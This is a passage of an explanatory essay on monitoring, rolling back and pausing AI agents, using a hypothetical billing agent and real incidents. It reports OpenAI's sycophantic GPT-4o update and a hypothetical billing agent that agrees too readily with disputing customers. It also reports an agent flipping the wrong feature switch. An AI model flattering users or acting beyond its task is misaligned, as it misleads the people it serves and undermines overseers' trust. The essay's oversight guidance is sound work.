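The billing firm could instead set a budget for errors above the normal 2%. A budget of half a percentage point allows 3,000 extra errors in 30 days. The fault uses 5% of that budget in nine hours, so an alert set at 5% would come in half the time. The firm would still need a reliable way to count serious errors.

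A budget for the whole service would also miss the fault during a canary release, so the firm still has to compare the two versions directly. Google suggests adding artificial traffic to services with few requests. The billing firm could do this overnight by sending the new version test conversations with known answers. The tests would cover only some of what customers ask. The firm should also keep the test results separate, because successful tests could hide failures in real conversations.

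The hospital evidence is most relevant to agents when alarms are frequent. In the two Dutch hospitals that Koomen and colleagues sampled, patient monitors gave each nurse an alarm about every four minutes. The billing detector fires about once every 15 days, which is unlikely to tire anyone. Forty such detectors would raise two or three alarms a day, about two of them false. An LLM judge that raised 1,240 flags a day would come much closer to hospital conditions if one person received them all.

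An engineer needs longer than a bedside nurse to check an alarm, because a wrong balance shows up only in the payment records. An automatic rollback does not depend on anyone's attention, so alarm fatigue affects it only if false rollbacks lead engineers to switch the trigger off.

Hospital alarm limits that ignore what is normal for a patient can cause needless alarms. One patient in a study by Drew and colleagues had a long-lasting irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The nurse had left the alarm limit at 130, so the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A billing agent's rollback trigger with a fixed limit could similarly fire at every month end if customers asked their hardest questions then.

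Drew and colleagues propose that monitors prompt the nurse to reconsider a limit that keeps setting off alarms. The billing firm could similarly review any trigger whose last ten alarms were all false. If 28% of alarms are real, ten in a row would be false by chance only about 4% of the time, so such a run suggests the trigger's limit no longer fits the agent.

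## When the supplier changes or retires the model

An agent can get worse even when the firm that owns it has changed nothing, in which case an alarm can be correct and a rollback still do nothing. Most firms rent their agent's model from a supplier such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and send it every request over the internet. The supplier decides which model answers, what software runs it and which requests to refuse.

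### Fixed names and moving names

Suppliers offer some models under an alias, a general name that they periodically point at a newer model. According to a copy of Google's changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026), the alias gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. Any agent that used the alias changed model that day. A supplier may reverse an update that goes badly, as OpenAI did with one to GPT-4o.

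A firm can avoid this by pinning, which means requesting an exact version of a model, often by a name that includes its release date. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, points out that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without changing the version number. Pinning therefore keeps the weights the same, but the supplier can still change its servers, software or filters.

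### The Claude degradation of August 2025

For 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August 2025 until 02:00 on 28 August, Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests. Users may have seen less intelligent answers, malformed replies and problems with tool calls. Anthropic attributed the fault to a change in the inference stack, the software that runs the model, in a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). Pinning the model version gave no protection because the weights were the same throughout. Anthropic rolled back the software for Opus 4.1, then found that Opus 4 had the same problem.

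Other faults overlapped with this one. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists a bug that affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and another that affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September. At the peak, up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes all the problems to bugs and says the company never lowers quality to cope with demand. One of the bugs corrupted the model's output but did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

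Firms could not have relied on Anthropic to warn them in time. The notice about Opus 4.1 came out after the rollback, and Anthropic admitted that the problems went unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it find the bugs.

### Filters and substitute models

A supplier can also block some requests or pass them to a different model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would answer the flagged requests, and Anthropic would tell the user each time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same arrangement. The classifiers sometimes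 flagged harmless requests, but on average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Firms that built their own software on Fable 5 had to arrange the substitution themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that a refused request still returns the success code, 200. The example refusal in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* contains no text. If the billing agent did not check for refusals, a customer could get an empty reply while the error rate stayed normal.

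Another of Anthropic's filters blocks requests for the model's internal reasoning and could easily affect a billing agent. A common cause of these refusals is a field named "reasoning" in a tool's input, which a firm might have added so that auditors could see why the agent issued each refund. Anthropic recommends no substitute model for these refusals, so the firm would have to change its prompt or tool.

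For other refusals, a firm can let Anthropic choose the substitute or specify up to three models itself. Anthropic's choice can change, so a firm that wants a fixed agent version should specify a model it has tested. After a substitution, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, and a firm that does not log that name will count the substitute's mistakes against the main model.

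Suppliers can also change a model's filters after launch. Fable 5's filter initially blocked almost all biology queries, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes later changes to that filter, which were made without renaming the model.

### How a trigger blames the wrong change

Suppose the billing firm gave all its customers a new prompt at noon on 25 August 2025, and a fault on the supplier's side doubled the agent's serious-error rate from 17:30. A trigger that compared error rates before and after the release would have flagged the prompt as the cause. Rolling back on the 26th would not have lowered the error rate. If the firm had instead rolled back at 20:00 on the 27th, the extra errors would have stopped six hours later, and the team would probably have credited the rollback and discarded a sound prompt. In either case, the fault would have caused about 940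 extra errors.

A canary release avoids this mistake when both versions use the same model, but it does not reveal the cause, since a failing billing database would produce the same pattern. If the new version uses a different model, a fault at the supplier can affect that version alone. Rolling back then helps customers, but the new version may be fine once the supplier has fixed its servers.

### A fixed test every day

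To separate these causes, the firm can run a fixed set of test tasks against the supplier's model every day, with the same prompt and settings and with recorded tool results in place of the live database. Since nothing on the firm's side varies, a lasting fall in the score suggests a change on the supplier's side. Li similarly uses fixed responses to detect changes in an LLM judge. The firm should score the tasks with exact checks where it can, so that a change in a judge is not mistaken for a change in the agent's model.

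| Live error rate | Fixed test | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | The firm's own release, its data or a new mix of customers | Compare versions and roll back if the new one is worse |
| Rises | Worse | The supplier | Run the test again, then switch model or remove permissions |
| Steady | Worse | Chance, or a supplier change that affects few customers | Run the test again |

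The tasks should be hard enough that the model fails some of them. Suppose the firm runs 200 tasks a day, of which the model normally fails about 20, and sends an alert at 32 or more failures. Chance alone would cause about two false alarms a year, and the test would detect a doubling of failures on the first day 93% of the time. With 200 easier tasks, of which the model normally fails four, an alert at ten or more failures would give a similar false-alarm rate but detect a doubling on the first day only 28% of the time. At 10 cents a task, either test costs $20 a day, or 1% of what the agent costs to run.

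The test can miss faults that affect only some requests. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers and failed twice as often there, the expected number of failures would rise only from 20 to about 23. The test can also miss faults in a feature that its tasks don't use. For about ten hours on 22 and 23 April 2026, Claude returned worse answers to some requests for output in a fixed format, according to *Incident History* (2026), a copy of Claude's status records. If the billing agent produces its refund requests in such a format, the test tasks should require it too.

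The firm should send the test through the same platform, account and region as its customers' conversations, because the bugs of August 2025 affected platforms differently. It is also more likely to notice an intermittent fault if it runs about eight tasks an hour instead of all 200 each morning.

### When there is nothing to return to

Anthropic says it retires old models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number. Retirement can leave a firm with a stored agent version that no longer works. Suppose the billing firm moved from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.8 in July 2026 and discovered on 10 August that the new version made serious errors in 4% of conversations, twice the old rate. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Opus 4.1 shut down on 5 August, and requests to it now fail. An automatic rollback would have switched the firm to an agent that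 could not answer at all.

The supplier can also retire the old model before slow signals arrive. Anthropic now gives at least 60 days' notice. If the firm spends 30 of those days testing a replacement, it has 30 days after the release in which it can still return to the old model. On Ant International's figures, only about 64% of the disputes from the first day's conversations would have arrived by the end of that period. The firm can gain time by starting tests before the supplier announces a retirement date.

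Suppliers can also retire other parts of an agent version. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for prompts stored on its platform and for Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents. After the shutdown, a firm that kept its only copy of an old prompt there could not restore the agent version that used it, even if the model were still available.

Occasionally a model disappears with almost no notice. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic said it had to disable the model for every customer to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Willison (2026) was sending the model a test message about once a minute, and the first failure came at 9:59pm. The error message suggested Opus 4.8 instead. On 30 June,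 Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). An agent that depended on Fable 5 alone would have been out of service for more than 18 days.

### Notice periods compared

Notice periods depend on the supplier and on where the firm buys the model. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* set a general minimum of six months' notice. By October, Anthropic had cut it to 60 days. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave exactly six months for GPT-5 and o3, which it shut down on 11 December 2026, but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would retire them on 14 January 2027.

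Cloud companies that resell models often set their own retirement dates. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft retired its standard deployments of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's own date. Microsoft began upgrading them automatically on 9 March, so an agent could have changed model without its owner doing anything. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model marketplace, the terms depend on when the model launched. *Model lifecycle* covers models launched from 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers earlier ones. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives the shortest notice of those compared here.

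| Platform | Minimum notice | Terms that affect a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Customized models retire with the model they came from. Some customers may be able to buy continued access. |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Each active model has an earliest retirement date, typically a year after launch. |
| Google Cloud (terms of May 2026) | None stated | Google announces the date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before retirement. |
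| AWS, newer models | 6 months for most, 45 days for others | The notice period is on each model's information card. |
| AWS, older models | 6 months | Customers may lose access to a retiring model after 15 days without using it. |
| Microsoft | Anthropic's dates for Claude, its own for OpenAI's models | Some deployments upgrade automatically. |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | The policy includes models with public weights, such as Llama. |

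Under AWS's 15-day rule, a firm that keeps an old model only as a reserve and sends it no requests may lose access months before the retirement date. Including that model in the daily test should prevent this and would also show whether it still works.

Published shutdown dates are not completely reliable. Google postponed one image model's shutdown by more than five months, to March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported in July 2026 that Gemini 2.5 Flash was returning "no longer available" errors ahead of schedule, though it soon came back. A firm should have its rollback script send the old model a test request before moving any traffic to it. OpenAI lets software look up a model's shutdown date, so the firm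 can store that date with each agent version.

### Preparing an alternative

The simplest backup is the same model from another host. It helps when one company's servers fail, but not when the model's maker withdraws it everywhere. For example, on 24 September 2025, errors at a supplier caused 80% of Claude Opus 4.1 requests and 22% of Opus 4 requests to fail in GitHub's Copilot coding assistant, according to *Claude Opus 4 is experiencing degraded performance* (2025), a copy of GitHub's incident report. Copilot offers models from several suppliers, and GitHub told users to pick other models. It then began work on adding more infrastructure providers.

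A model from a second supplier also protects the firm if the first supplier retires its model, but it needs far more testing. Nubank had to change its prompt when it moved between two models from the same supplier, and a different supplier's model may also call tools differently. The firm needs a separate agent version for the second model, with its own prompt, tests and recalibrated monitors. It can then send that version 1% of live traffic, or 200 conversations a day. After ten days it would have the roughly 2,000 conversations needed to tell a 3% error rate from the normal 2%. It should also check that the second supplier will accept all 20,000 conversations a day at short notice.

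Price or processing location can rule out a model that passes every test. One developer wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that the recommended replacements did not seem to be available for processing in Canada, where the service had to keep its data. Another complained in *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models* that the price of output had risen from about $0.40 to $2.50 per million tokens. If the cost of a billing conversation rose from 10 cents to 60, the firm's 50-cent cap would cut off ordinary conversations.

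Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the firm can keep using one for as long as it likes if it runs the model itself. If it rents the model from a host such as DigitalOcean, it may get only two weeks to find a replacement. To run the model itself, the firm must handle an average of about 14 conversations and 70 model calls a minute, and more at busy times. It should test its servers at peak load and check their answers against those from a trusted installation. The firm may make mistakes in its own serving software, but it can choose when to update that software and can roll it back.

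If no other model is ready, the firm can reduce what the agent may do, for example by removing its refund tool. The firm should first test that, without the tool, the agent tells customers that staff will handle the refund and does not claim to have paid it. It also needs enough staff for the extra work. If the agent handles 20,000 conversations a day and one in 20 involves a refund, staff will have 1,000 more cases a day.

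A firm can safely automate the switch to a tested reserve when the main model stops responding, but a fall in quality needs more care. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 conversations a day, and the main model normally makes serious errors in 2% of them and the reserve in 3%. If a supplier's fault has raised the main model's rate to 4%, switching prevents 200 errors a day. If the alarm is false, switching causes 200 a day. The switch is worthwhile only if a real fault is more likely than not. The firm can check by running the fixed test again for $20, since a sound model would reach 32 failures by chance only about once in 190 runs.

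## What human judgment adds and where it fails

Rerunning a test delays a response by a few minutes. Having an engineer investigate an alarm usually takes longer, and people who run live software disagree about whether the wait is worth it.

Advocates of automation argue that people are slow, inconsistent and unavailable when asleep. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), nobody normally watches a release. Clare Liguori, an engineer there, says in InfoQ's *Clare Liguori on Automating Safe and “Hands-Off” Deployments at AWS* that when a release sets off an alarm, the rollback has usually begun before the on-call engineer logs in. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* also advises customers to set conditions in advance that start a rollback automatically. Rousseau (2026), in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, wants the error budget to trigger rollbacks, "not ... a human's judgment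 call", though he adds that it is too early to claim this works. His company, Rootly, sells incident-management software.

Advocates of human judgment reply that metrics miss problems that nobody thought to measure. One of Rousseau's own examples supports them. While moving Rootly's feature switches to a new provider, an AI agent flipped the wrong switch in the wrong system. The code was correct and the tests passed, so a feature stayed broken in the company's test environment for hours before anyone noticed. People also found about 70% of the silent failures that Wu documented.

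Liguori writes that new services at Amazon often start with a manual approval step, because a team can't tell at first whether a lack of alerts means the service is healthy or an alarm is missing. The team removes the step once having a person watch the release no longer adds anything. Her experience is with conventional software, where a bad release tends to raise error rates or response times.

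### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how the update passed the company's checks.

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety tests, and experts tried the model by hand in what staff called "vibe checks". OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old model. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update.

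The user ratings were a weaker check than they appeared because the update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial therefore partly measured what the training had encouraged. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were not looking specifically for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching emotional reliance. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it chose the results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

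OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could tell that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

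Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was following evaluations and user tests over the vibe checks. But people made that decision, not an automatic rule. Some people noticed the fault, and others read their warning and overrode it, so the case is evidence both for and against human judgment.

OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If one update in five were bad, and testers had misgivings about 95% of the bad ones and a third of the sound ones, about 42% of the updates they doubted would be bad. That could still justify postponing a launch for a week of further tests, because a short delay usually does far less harm than a bad release.

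ChatGPT is a consumer assistant, and a conversation about someone's feelings can't be checked against a payment record. A billing agent could develop a similar fault by agreeing too readily with customers who dispute a charge. Satisfaction would rise and escalations would fall, but the problem would show up once someone thought to audit the refunds.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates before release.

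### Statistical rules and expert judgment

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple formulas predicted outcomes such as patients' recovery at least as well as clinicians did in nearly every study available. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues later combined many more studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%.

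A formula has the advantage of weighing the same facts the same way every time. This helps with questions such as whether the billing agent's serious-error rate has doubled, which an engineer would struggle to answer by reading conversations. At six minutes per check, an engineer can read five random conversations in half an hour. The chance that at least one contains a serious error is 18% if the version is faulty and 10% if it is sound. Wald's sequential test gives a far better answer because it uses hundreds of conversations.

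Meehl also described an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, which could not have included every rare event. Similarly, an engineer might know that the payments team is moving its database this morning and that every balance will be an hour out of date until noon, so rolling back the agent would achieve nothing.

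People tend to find too many exceptions to a formula's predictions. Meehl and two colleagues warned in 1989 that clinicians do this when they are free to override the formula, and the Microsoft team that overrode Gandalf made the same mistake. A broken leg is a good reason to override a prediction because anyone can check it and it nearly settles the question. The billing firm could require engineers who dismiss an alarm to write down a similarly checkable and decisive fact, such as the time of the database move, rather than an impression such as "this looks like noise."

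### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital was using a model from the software company Epic to warn staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient, nurses reported too many alerts and the hospital paused them. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the hospital's AI committee took the model out of use.

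*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted a sepsis model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems.

| Week | Patients | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
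| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

An automatic monitor might have detected the change before the nurses complained. The share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks, so a rise to 15% would have stood out. However, these figures cover all 24 hospitals, and Michigan's may have moved differently. The number of alerts was a poorer signal because the hospitals had far fewer patients.

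But the monitor could not have determined what the hospital should do, because deciding whether the alerts were still useful required knowledge of the disease and the wards. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed an alert. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were correct. They point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched, and that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis.

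The evidence that the committee decided correctly is limited. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but one of them chairs the committee. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Michigan researchers later found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study. If the researchers were right, the hospital lost little by pausing the alerts.

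Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for clinicians to report a suspected fault, and tell them what happened to the report. In the billing firm, the staff who take over conversations are likely to see the agent's mistakes before any engineer does. The firm could give them a button that sends the engineering team the conversation and the version of the agent that handled it, and the firm could answer each report within a day.

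### Automation bias and fatigue

Asking a person to review an alarm adds little if the person agrees with the software without checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. An engineer makes an error of commission by approving an unnecessary rollback that the software recommended, and an error of omission by ignoring customers' complaints because the dashboard shows no problem.

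Deferring to an automated tool can make people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the product and chose its error rate, so these figures do not predict how often people will defer to a real tool.

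Engineers who review billing errors may be especially prone to this bias because a wrong balance is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Adding an explanation does not reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more. The same review describes a study of 223 health professionals who were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

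Fatigue can also keep people from examining the alarm at all. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* links frequent, unspecific alerts to staff overriding or disabling the tool. The nurses in Bonafide's study responded more slowly towards the end of the working day. An engineer who has just woken up also thinks less clearly, an effect called sleep inertia. It usually fades within an hour, but a rollback decision often has to come sooner. Most of this evidence is from health care, and on-call engineers may do better or worse.

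### How clinical trials combine limits and discretion

Clinical trials have a similar problem, since a treatment may prove harmful or clearly beneficial before the trial ends. In many trials, an independent committee examines the results so far, using a statistical limit as a guide.

*Tranexamic acid for the prevention of postpartum bleeding in women with anaemia* is the plan for WOMAN-2, a trial of a drug to prevent heavy bleeding after childbirth. Under the plan, the committee reveals early results only if they prove harm or benefit beyond reasonable doubt and would substantially change what doctors prescribe. According to the plan, no purely mathematical rule can define such proof, but these rules strongly influence what counts as proof. The committee generally looks for a difference of at least three standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 370 looks.

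Another committee has more freedom to act on safety. *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment* is the protocol for a UK trial of drugs to prevent blood clots. Its statistical limits are non-binding, and the committee can recommend stopping the trial at any time if it sees an excess of avoidable harm, even if no statistical criterion has been met. A second committee then has to endorse the decision.

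The billing firm could use two limits in a canary release. If the new version's error rate exceeds the old one's by three standard errors, the firm rolls back automatically. If the difference is between 1.64 and three standard errors, an engineer decides. With the standard fault, the difference passes the lower limit after about three and a half hours on average and the upper limit after about 12 hours. The engineer has about eight hours to find out more, during which the fault adds about seven serious errors. The firm should fix the times of its checks in advance or use an anytime-valid test.

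The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2006 guidance that a data monitoring committee may have no chance to influence a short trial. It suggested planned pauses so that the committee can review the data before the next group of patients enrols. A firm can do the same by holding a new version of an agent at 5% of traffic until someone has reviewed the results. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is a draft replacement for the 2006 guidance.

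The FDA also recommends keeping trial investigators and anyone with a serious financial conflict of interest off the committee. People with strong views about the treatment may also be unsuitable. By the same reasoning, the engineer who built the new version should not be the only person to review an alarm about it.

### When a review is worth the wait

At full traffic, the standard fault adds about 17 serious errors an hour, so about eight occur during a 30-minute review. At $225 each, they cost about $1,900. In a canary release, less than one extra error occurs on average during the same review, at a cost of about $94.

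A reviewer can also reach the wrong answer. As in the earlier rule for deciding when to act on an alarm, let p be the probability of a fault, F the cost of a false rollback and M the cost of leaving a fault in place for a day. Let D be the cost of the delay when the fault is real, s the share of false alarms that the reviewer correctly dismisses, and m the share of real faults that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. A review then costs less on average than an immediate rollback when:

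(1 − p)sF > p(D + mM)

The left side is the money saved when the reviewer prevents false rollbacks. The right side is the cost of the delay and of faults the reviewer lets through. The formula leaves out the engineer's time, which is only $50 for half an hour.

Suppose the reviewer correctly dismisses 80% of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of real faults. With the costs used earlier, the average cost of each alarm is:

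| Situation | Chance of a fault | Immediate rollback | 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full traffic, ordinary day | 28% | $7,200 | $3,200 |
| Full traffic, first day of a release | 83% | $1,700 | $5,600 |
| Canary release, first day | 83% | $1,600 | $600 |

On an ordinary day at full traffic, the delay accounts for only about $500 of the $3,200. Most of the rest comes from the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly dismissed more than about 21% of real faults, an immediate rollback would be cheaper. A firm that wants better reviews should therefore work on accuracy before speed.

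On the first day of a full release, an alarm is so likely to be real that even a perfect reviewer is worth waiting for only if they answer within about 33 minutes. In a canary release, the reviewer can take longer because the fault reaches few customers.

These averages do not apply to faults that justify stopping the agent the first time they happen, such as a leak of bank details.

### What the on-call engineer needs

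An alert that contains only "serious-error rate above limit" could leave the engineer searching through logs for most of the half-hour. A useful alert would include:

- **Examples.** Five flagged conversations with the matching payment records are enough to show what kind of mistake the agent is making. They should come from the largest group of similar failures, because the engineer's task is to find a cause and the detector has already estimated the rate.
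- **Recent changes.** The list should cover releases, prompt edits, database work and notices from the model's supplier over the past two days, with times. It should include other teams' changes, which are the most likely source of a fact the detector lacks.
- **Affected groups.** The engineer needs error rates by agent version, language, product and channel, with the counts behind them.
- **A default.** The alert should state what will happen if nobody answers, and when.

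The firm should show the engineer the examples before any recommendation from the software, so that the engineer can form a view first. This should reduce automation bias.

When no reviewer responds, the best default is whatever the firm would do if a review were impossible. At full traffic, an alarm with a 28% chance of being real justifies an automatic rollback, so the system should roll back if nobody responds within 30 minutes. In a canary release, rolling back on the same alarm costs about $6,600 on average and doing nothing costs about $1,300, so the new version can stay at 5% of traffic until morning. Without a default, leaving an alert unread for eight hours overnight would lead to about 133 extra serious errors at full traffic, compared with about eight under the 30-minute limit.

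The firm also needs to know how accurate its engineers are. It can test them by replaying old alarms whose causes it has since established and asking each engineer to decide from the information available at the time. Relying on live alarms would take too long, because the billing detector raises only 19 real ones in 1,000 days. Out of 20 real faults, an engineer who wrongly dismisses 5% would miss one on average, and one who wrongly dismisses 20% would miss four.

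## Who has the authority to stop the agent

An engineer who judges an alarm correctly can still lose hours waiting for somebody else to approve the rollback. Firms often put one manager in charge of an agent, which merges four separate rights. The billing firm could divide them like this:

| Right | What the holder may do | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop the agent or remove one of its permissions | Any support clerk for the refund tool, the on-call engineer for the whole agent |
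| Order a rollback | Return traffic to an earlier version | The on-call engineer |
| Veto | Cancel somebody else's pause or rollback | The head of the billing service |
| Restart | Give back the permission or the traffic | The head of the billing service, with an engineer who did not build the version |

Pausing the agent should require less seniority than restarting it, because a pause is urgent and takes less knowledge. A clerk who sees three wrong refunds knows enough to stop refunds, but probably doesn't know what caused the errors. Whoever restarts the agent needs to know the cause, and can usually take longer to decide because staff or an earlier version is doing the work in the meantime.

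A veto can cancel out the other rights. If a manager can refuse a pause before it takes effect, the clerk can only request one. If the manager cancels the pause afterwards, the agent resumes, so the manager should need the same evidence as for a restart. The Microsoft release manager who bypassed Gandalf used such a veto, and the regression Gandalf had flagged was real.

### The case against local authority

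Some clerks will stop the agent carelessly, and some may want it to fail. In a 2026 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI agents, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their firm's AI strategy. Writer's examples of sabotage include using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would switch off a working agent.

IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect* raises the problem that when everyone may stop the work, each person can assume that somebody else will. A policy that lets workers stop the work also often obliges them to, and the employer can then blame those who did not. To keep responsibility clear, a firm can let every clerk pause refunds but make one supervisor on each shift responsible for deciding what to do when a clerk reports a problem.

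The harm from careless stops depends on what the clerk can stop. If one billing conversation in 20 involves a refund, removing the refund tool for an hour sends about 42 requests to staff, which costs $250, plus $100 for an engineer to investigate. The standard fault costs $3,750 an hour at full traffic, so removing the tool is worthwhile even if clerks are right only one time in ten. The 48% threshold for pausing the whole agent is a good reason to leave that decision to the on-call engineer.

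### Toyota's cord

Toyota UK's *Andon* explains that every worker on the company's assembly lines may stop production by pulling a cord. The cord is first of all a call for help. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. The worker pulls the cord, which sounds an alarm and lights a lamp for that workstation.
2. The line keeps moving to the end of the current job, perhaps 5 to 30 seconds away, while a team leader comes to help.
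3. If they fix the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
4. If they don't, one segment of the line stops. Small stocks of part-built cars keep the next segment working for a while.

The line stops only at the end of a job because interrupting people halfway through a task could cause more mistakes. Similarly, the billing agent should finish recording any refund it has already paid before it pauses. The firm could also copy the delay by giving the on-call engineer five minutes to respond before the refund tool switches off. This would allow one or two more wrong refunds but might prevent some needless pauses.

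People who have a cord may not pull it. In Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007), the consultant Mark Graban quotes a BBC report that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford plant in Michigan pulled it twice. Gemba Academy, a training company, puts the figure for Toyota's Kentucky plant at about 5,000 a day, which would make the gap even wider.

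The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Jeff Liker, who has written about Toyota's methods, told Graban that Ford had also created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord. Ford's finance department then announced that it would compare the plant with one that had no team leaders and might abolish the role. Liker thinks the approach failed because of the old culture but would have worked with more time.

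Graban argues in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) that a worker who pulls the cord faces immediate, visible consequences, while the consequences of staying silent come later and fall on somebody else. A clerk who pauses a billing agent is in the same position. The supervisor's reaction to the first mistaken pause will probably affect how often clerks pause the agent afterward.

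### Amazon's version for customer service

Amazon gave a similar power to its customer-service staff. Marc Onetto, its former head of operations, describes the scheme in McKinsey Quarterly's *When Toyota met e-commerce*. When a customer reports a defect that keeps recurring, the employee can take the product off the website until Amazon fixes the problem. Onetto reports that 98% of these stops were for a real defect.

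That is a precision of 98%, which suggests that careless stops were rare. Recall is unknown because Onetto does not report how many defective products stayed on sale. Baudin (2014), in *When Toyota met e-commerce*, objects to the comparison with Toyota, whose workers are supposed to pull the cord whenever they notice anything wrong, without waiting for repeated complaints. Waiting makes sense when a stop removes a product from sale. The billing firm loses far less by pausing refunds, so its clerks would probably be waiting too long if 98% of their pauses were justified.

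### Stop-work authority

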